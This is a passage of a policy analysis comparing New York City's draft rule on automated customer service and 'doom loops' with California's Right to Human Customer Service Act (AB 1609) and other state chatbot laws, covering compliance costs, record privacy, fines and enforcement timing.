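A small business that answers its own phone wouldn't have to change much, because the rule covers only automated customer service. But a literal reading of the draft might cover even a barbershop's answering machine, since the machine arguably handles all the communication in a call. The owner could probably comply by recording a new greeting that promises a call back by the next day. Requiring the owner to count how many callers left a second message within 72 hours would make much less sense.

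Some compliance costs are also about the same however many customers a business has. Suppose the software and record-keeping cost $5,000 a year. A business whose chatbot has 2,000 conversations a year would pay $2.50 per conversation, while one with two million would pay a quarter of a cent. If the chatbot saves the smaller business only $0.70 per conversation, it saves $1,400 a year, which is too little to cover the $5,000.

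Some small businesses might then drop their chatbots and answer the phone themselves, which could suit their customers. Others might have nobody to answer it and stop offering support outside business hours. The cost could also be lower than in this example, because small businesses usually buy their chatbots from a supplier. The supplier could build the notice, the route to a person and the yearly counts once, then spread the cost over all its clients.

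DCWP could exempt the smallest businesses from the record-keeping but keep the other duties. A cutoff based on the number of automated conversations would fit the purpose better than one based on the number of employees. An app company with two employees may have half a million customers, so an employee cutoff would exempt a company whose chatbot affects far more people than a barbershop's answering machine.

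In Colorado, Crenshaw also asked for a published estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. DCWP could produce a simple estimate by asking a few chatbot suppliers what they would charge for the required counts. If the answer was $200 a year, there would be less reason to exempt any business.

### Records and customers' privacy

Large companies will find it harder to argue that keeping the records is too much work. A company that tracks its containment rate already counts most of what DCWP wants, and if its customers log in, it can find repeat users with a simple search.

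A better objection is that the records could expose private information. A business has to recognize repeat users to count them, and a log showing who contacted a pharmacy or debt collector can be sensitive even without the conversation itself. Keeping more data also gives hackers more to steal. Morano's bill would set data security requirements for chatbot providers, so the city could require more records under one measure and tighter protection of them under another.

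These goals are compatible if businesses keep only what they need. A company could store a scrambled version of each customer's account number for 72 hours, add one to its tally if the same number appeared again, and then delete the scrambled number. DCWP would get its count without a permanent list of names. The individual interaction logs that the draft also requires are a bigger concern because they could be kept much longer. The final rule could specify how long businesses must keep them and which details to leave out.

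### Reaching an employee who can't help

A customer who gets past the chatbot to an employee can still be left without help if the employee has no power to reverse a charge. Brinsa writes that such a company has "staffed the dead end". In a summary of the essay in Chatbots Behaving Badly, he advises companies buying a chatbot to decide who will be responsible for a customer's problem after the handoff, and whether that person can fix it.

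The rule's most serious weakness as a way of getting people's money back is that the draft regulates automated systems. An employee who gives the same useless answer five times might not violate the ban on doom loops, although the older bans on deceptive and unconscionable practices would still apply. The city would also have trouble writing a rule about which employees may approve refunds, because a gym, for example, could reasonably let a new front-desk employee return $60 but not $6,000.

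Even an employee with no authority can still be of some use. If an employee refuses the refund, the former gym member can write down the employee's name, the date and the reason. Those notes are better evidence for a complaint to DCWP or a credit card dispute than a chat in which a machine kept sending the same article. The employee may also tell a manager that the billing system is charging people who have cancelled, which a badly designed chatbot would not do.

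DCWP could address part of the problem by requiring the logs in the draft rule to also show whether the employee resolved the complaint. It could then spot a company where 90% of callers reached a person but hardly any got an answer. Companies might judge their own success too generously, so DCWP would still need to check a sample of cases against customers' accounts.

### Are the fines too low?

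A large company could easily afford a few fines of up to $3,500, and it may not expect to get caught. Suppose an airline saves $200,000 a year by making its employees hard to reach and has a one in ten chance of getting caught each year. A penalty would have to be about $2 million to cancel out the expected gain. If the airline had no earlier violations, DCWP would need to count more than 570 new ones to fine it that much.

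DCWP could make the fines much more effective without raising them if the final text counted each affected customer as a separate violation.

The city can also take money from companies by means other than fines. In September, the administration announced a record $131.5 million recovery from the delivery company DoorDash (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). Reaching that amount with $3,500 fines would take more than 37,000 violations.

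The DoorDash case was about workers, so it isn't a close guide to what customers could recover, but it shows that large companies can't assume the city will settle for a few thousand dollars. In a doom loop case, much would depend on whether DCWP could identify the people who lost money and show how much the company owed them. A gym's billing records would make this fairly easy, but an airline's records might not show which passengers gave up on a refund because they couldn't reach anyone.

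### What has to happen before enforcement

DCWP still has to review the comments, settle the text and get the Law Department's approval. If it finishes as quickly as it did with the click-to-cancel rule, it would publish the rule around February 19, 2027. The rule could then take effect around March 21 if DCWP gives businesses only the usual minimum of 30 days.

Levine's promised transition period would start after the rule takes effect, according to Sundaram, so the rule may be in force for weeks or months before DCWP starts penalizing companies. Levine hasn't said how long the period would last. In Colorado, Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between publication and the first duties, or a grace period or staged deadlines. A 12-month wait in New York would last until about February 2028. That seems too long for a new greeting or chat notice, but a company that has to replace its phone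 system might need several months.

DCWP could stage the deadlines by requiring the notice after 30 days, a route to a person after 90 and the records after a year. Customers would get the most useful parts early, and businesses would have longer to set up the records, which may require new software.

DCWP could ease the transition by promising lenient early enforcement or by setting a later compliance date in the rule. In Colorado, the attorney general's office promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that such a policy statement doesn't bind future enforcement. If the Council passes the POWER Act, a similar promise from Levine might also fail to protect businesses from private lawsuits. A later compliance date would give businesses firmer protection, but it would delay the rule's benefits for customers.

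DCWP may change a rule's effective date after publishing it. In August, the agency proposed changing the February effective date of a debt collection rule, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026). It scheduled a hearing on that change for September 17, at least its fifth on debt collection rules since December 2022. The customer service rule may also need later amendments, particularly if DCWP leaves the vaguest terms undefined and companies disagree with the agency about what they mean.

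## California's law of January 2027 and other states' rules

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) takes effect on January 1, 2027, while New York City is still working on its rule. The act requires very large companies to let customers ask for a person, and to try to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment. The final version requires much less than the original proposal.

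### How five minutes became fifteen

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, introduced the bill on January 20, 2026. The first version only declared that the Legislature intended to write such a law. Its targets were human support at large businesses from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day and waits of no more than five minutes, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

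A union, the Communications Workers of America District 9, sponsored the bill, according to *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), from the assemblymember's office. Several other unions supported it because they feared that chatbots would displace workers, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. So the bill was about jobs as well as waiting times, and the unions had their own interest in companies employing more people.

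By late March the bill contained actual requirements. The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show how far lawmakers later loosened them:

| | Bill in March 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| What the company must do | Meet the limits | Make a good-faith effort to meet them |
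| Complaint process for customers who can't reach anyone | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000, for a pattern of violations | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |

By April, lawmakers had already moved to 15 minutes and a good-faith effort, but that version gave customers some choices that the final law leaves out. According to an earlier analysis from the California Legislature, a company had to estimate the wait and let the customer choose between an appointment and a connection as soon as feasible. The customer could also choose between text, email and phone. Under the enacted law, the company has to try to provide either a quick connection or an appointment. Nothing in its text lets the customer choose, so someone whose flight leaves in three hours could get an appointment for the next morning.

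Business groups opposed the bill throughout. In April a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it covered free services and didn't make clear who counted as a Californian, for example whether a state resident away at school in New York would (CalChamber (2026)). The final law deals with both points by excluding free services and using the customer's account address. The coalition was still opposed in June, when CalChamber argued that the bill would be expensive for companies and could raise prices and make service worse.

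Legislative staff disagreed about how bad chatbots are. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that "everybody hates them", which is an exaggeration, since half of the customers in Gartner's 2026 survey said generative AI makes service easier. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, was more balanced, warning of "chatbot purgatory" but noting that chatbots can answer many routine questions quickly and at any hour.

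The Assembly approved the final version by 58 votes to 18 on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28.

### Did the amendments answer the critics?

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, sent lawmakers its objections on March 25, when the bill still had the five-minute limit. Its *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argues that demand for customer service routinely rises and falls, that companies use chatbots partly to cope with this, and that a fixed limit would force them to hire more agents instead.

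This is more serious for smaller companies. The call center in the earlier example has ten employees and gets 95 six-minute calls an hour. By the same queueing formula, about 54% of its callers would wait more than five minutes, and about 24% would wait more than 15. At a call center with 100 employees and 950 calls an hour, fewer than 1% of callers would wait more than five minutes, even though each employee is just as busy. Random peaks matter less in a large group because an employee is almost always about to finish a call.

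Random variation alone wouldn't have made a five-minute limit impossible to meet for most of the companies that AB 1609 covers, but a predictable Monday morning rush could have, and so could a storm that grounds an airline's flights. The final law is much more flexible in both cases. A company can offer appointments during the rush, and it doesn't violate the law if an emergency or another unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible.

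The amendments did less to address the foundation's second objection, which was about proving violations. The March bill didn't require companies to log how long customers waited, so the attorney general would have had to rely on complaints to show that a company kept missing the limit. The enacted law doesn't require logs either, and it drops the complaint process. A prosecutor can now act on a single violation without proving a pattern, but must also show that the company didn't make a good-faith effort.

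The foundation probably overstated the problem, though. Large call centers normally track their waiting times to plan shifts, and a prosecutor can demand those records in an investigation or lawsuit. Deciding which company to investigate is harder. New York's draft would help more with that, because DCWP could ask for figures that every business already has to compile.

The foundation itself proposed judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, regardless of whether a human or a machine does the work. This fits what most customers want. The former gym member wants the $60 back and may not care who returns it. Such a rule would also leave companies free to replace agents with better AI.

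But someone would have to define "resolved". If the gym correctly refuses a refund because the customer never cancelled, the customer may say the problem isn't resolved, while the gym says it is. A prosecutor would have to investigate the dispute to decide who is right, and do the same for thousands of others to judge the company as a whole. Checking whether a phone line has a way to reach a person takes a few minutes. California kept this simpler test, which a company can pass if its agents answer promptly, even if they don't solve any problems.

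### What the enacted law requires

*AB 1609*, as published by GovBuddy (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. They must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service platform, including the phone. A menu option or a spoken request is enough, and customers don't have to wait for the chatbot to fail.

This part of the law has no good-faith exception. A company that offers no way to ask for a person violates it, however well its chatbot works. The good-faith language applies to the time limits and weakens them considerably. A company acts in good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. For example, if an airline staffs its phones so that 95% of callers normally get through within 15 minutes, a passenger who waits 40 minutes probably has no case.

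California's law requires a company to accept a customer's request to speak to a human and make a reasonable attempt to meet it within 15 minutes or schedule it within one business day. News coverage tends to miss that the company only has to make a reasonable attempt to meet the deadline, much as it did with New York's draft. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, tells readers that they will have a right to speak to a human and that a company "must" meet the request or schedule it within those times.

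The appointment must be for a specific time within one business day, so a customer who asks at 4 p.m. on a Friday might wait until Monday afternoon. After an agent answers, the company must also try not to keep the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total.

Customers have these rights only during regular business hours. The law defines these as the hours when the company customarily provides customer service, excluding holidays and days when it is ordinarily closed. But it says they also "include" ten hours a day over a five-day week, or eight hours a day over seven days. This looks like a minimum of 50 or 56 hours a week, down from the 70 hours in the January plan. However, an earlier version said "at least 10 hours per day", and a company could argue that lawmakers removed those words because they no longer wanted a minimum.

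Several exceptions narrow the law further:

- The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, contact form or voicemail.
- A company that has no phone support on January 1, 2027 doesn't have to add it, provided customers can promptly reach an agent in another way.
- Hospitals are exempt for almost everything related to care, including billing and insurance.
- Phone and water services are exempt if they comply with certain state utility rules.
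- Consumer reporting agencies, which compile people's credit histories, are exempt.

Leaving out credit reporting companies is hard to justify as consumer protection. People usually can't choose their credit reporting company, and an error in a credit report can cost someone a loan. Lawmakers may have left these companies out because federal law already has a process for disputing such errors, but that process doesn't guarantee a conversation with a person.

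The exclusion of free services may also be broader than it sounds. The law excludes "services or parts of services" that offer a free option with a chance to pay for more. Suppose a music app has a free version with advertisements and a paid version for $12 a month. The company could argue that the whole app is excluded because it has a free option. A paying subscriber would reply that only the free part is excluded. The subscriber's reading is more sensible, but a court may have to settle the question.

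Under a special rule, pharmacies can meet the time requirement by returning a phone call within one business hour. New York's draft doesn't guarantee a callback, so this rule would better suit the New Yorker who only wanted to leave a message for the pharmacy.

### California and New York compared

The two measures overlap, but each is stricter in some respects. The New York column relies on Sundaram's account of the draft and the one in Chatbots Behaving Badly.

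| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Businesses of any size that serve consumers in the city |
| Technologies | AI chatbots for the disclosure; all customer service platforms for the route to a person | AI chatbots, scripted chatbots and phone menus |
| What triggers the duty | The customer asks for a person | The business uses an automated system |
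| Time limit | 15 minutes, with a good-faith effort | None; help must be "reasonable and timely" |
| Permitted substitutes | An appointment within one business day | One of seven alternatives, if nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long |
| Disclosure | If a reasonable person is likely to think the chatbot is human | Always, at the start |
| Records | None | Yearly figures and logs of interactions |
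| Who enforces it | Public prosecutors | DCWP |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each later violation, plus restitution |
| Ten violations | Up to $95,000 | $29,575 |

The size threshold makes the biggest difference. If the former member's gym has one location and $2 million in revenue, California's law wouldn't apply, while New York's draft would require a way out of the phone menu. If the gym belongs to a national chain with $1 billion in revenue, both would apply. A customer who called at nine in the evening might still get no help in California, because the law doesn't require the chain to do anything outside its regular hours. In New York, the chain would at least have to offer an alternative such as an email address.

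California is more lenient about when a company can use a substitute. A company there may offer an appointment even when its agents are free, which New York's draft wouldn't allow. But California sets a deadline for the appointment, while most of New York's alternatives have none.

California's penalties are higher, but the $95,000 is a maximum, and a judge could order much less. AB 1609 doesn't define what counts as a single violation either. If each of 200 customers counted as one, the maximum would be $1,995,000 in California, compared with $694,575 in New York. AB 1609 itself doesn't provide for refunds, so a prosecutor seeking them would have to use another law. It also doesn't let customers sue. New York's draft wouldn't either, though the POWER Act could change that.

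A national company could probably satisfy both California's law and New York City's proposed rule with a single system. It would tell every customer at the start that the service is automated, accept a request for a person at any point, and give an estimated wait. If the wait was too long, it would book a callback within one business day. It would also keep the records New York would require. The US Chamber of Commerce's worry about conflicting local rules therefore doesn't seem to apply to these two, although a company that complied only with California's law would have to do more to comply with New York's.

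Software suppliers have started to prepare. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their AI customer service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes it a little cheaper for companies to let customers leave the chatbot, but it also gives Zendesk a financial reason to keep them there. Companies should therefore check how easily customers can find the option to reach a person.

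### A fixed limit or a reasonable wait?

With a numerical limit, customers can tell whether 15 minutes have passed, and companies can work out how many agents they need to comply. New York's draft does not give customers or companies that certainty.

But California's law applies the same 15-minute limit to very different problems. Fifteen minutes is an acceptable wait for someone returning a T-shirt, but a long one for someone whose stolen bank card is being used in a shop. DCWP could treat only the second wait as unreasonable, while under California's law a bank that answers fraud calls in 14 minutes is within the limit.

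A company may also meet a time limit by letting service worsen in ways the law doesn't measure. It could move experienced staff from fixing billing errors to answering phones, or push agents to end calls quickly so that the next caller gets through in time. The limits on later holds prevent an agent from answering after 14 minutes and immediately putting the customer back on hold for an hour, but they don't prevent an agent from hanging up too soon.

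The two approaches differ less in practice than on paper. California's good-faith test also involves judging what is reasonable, so lawyers there may also argue over whether a company's staffing was sensible, though the 15-minute figure would give them a starting point.

California's law may also affect how quickly companies answer New Yorkers. A large retailer that has hired enough people to answer most Californians within 15 minutes will have trouble convincing DCWP that 40 minutes is the best it can do in New York. DCWP couldn't use that argument against a shop with two employees.

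### Is New York's rule the first of its kind?

The Mamdani administration makes this claim, but Newsom signed AB 1609 in California 22 days before the city announced its proposal. Sundaram's article, published on the day of the announcement, repeats the city's claim and adds that few if any state laws focus on customer service chatbots. It doesn't mention AB 1609, whose official title is "Customer service chatbots".

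California also had an earlier, narrower law on food delivery companies such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. Newsom signed it in October 2025, a year before New York proposed its rule. CX Dive reports that the companies can still use automated customer service, but they must let a customer promptly connect with a human if the automated system can't address the problem.

Most other state chatbot laws deal with safety, especially for children, or require companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. Sundaram cites a count by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, of more than 120 chatbot bills in 37 states.

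Maine's 2025 law requires a business to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. This is close to California's test. Utah generally requires an ordinary business to disclose its use of generative AI only when a customer clearly asks, though people in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk situations. New York City's draft would go further than either law by requiring a notice at the start of every automated exchange, even if nobody asked or was likely to be fooled. Neither Maine's law nor Utah's requires a business to give customers a way out of an automated loop.

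The city has a better case for a narrower claim. Its draft would ban the loops themselves and require yearly records and a route to a person, and it would apply to small businesses and old phone menus as well as large companies with AI chatbots. None of the state laws described here does all of that. The administration called its click-to-cancel rule the first "municipal" one in the country, and its claim about customer service would be much easier to defend if it added the same word.
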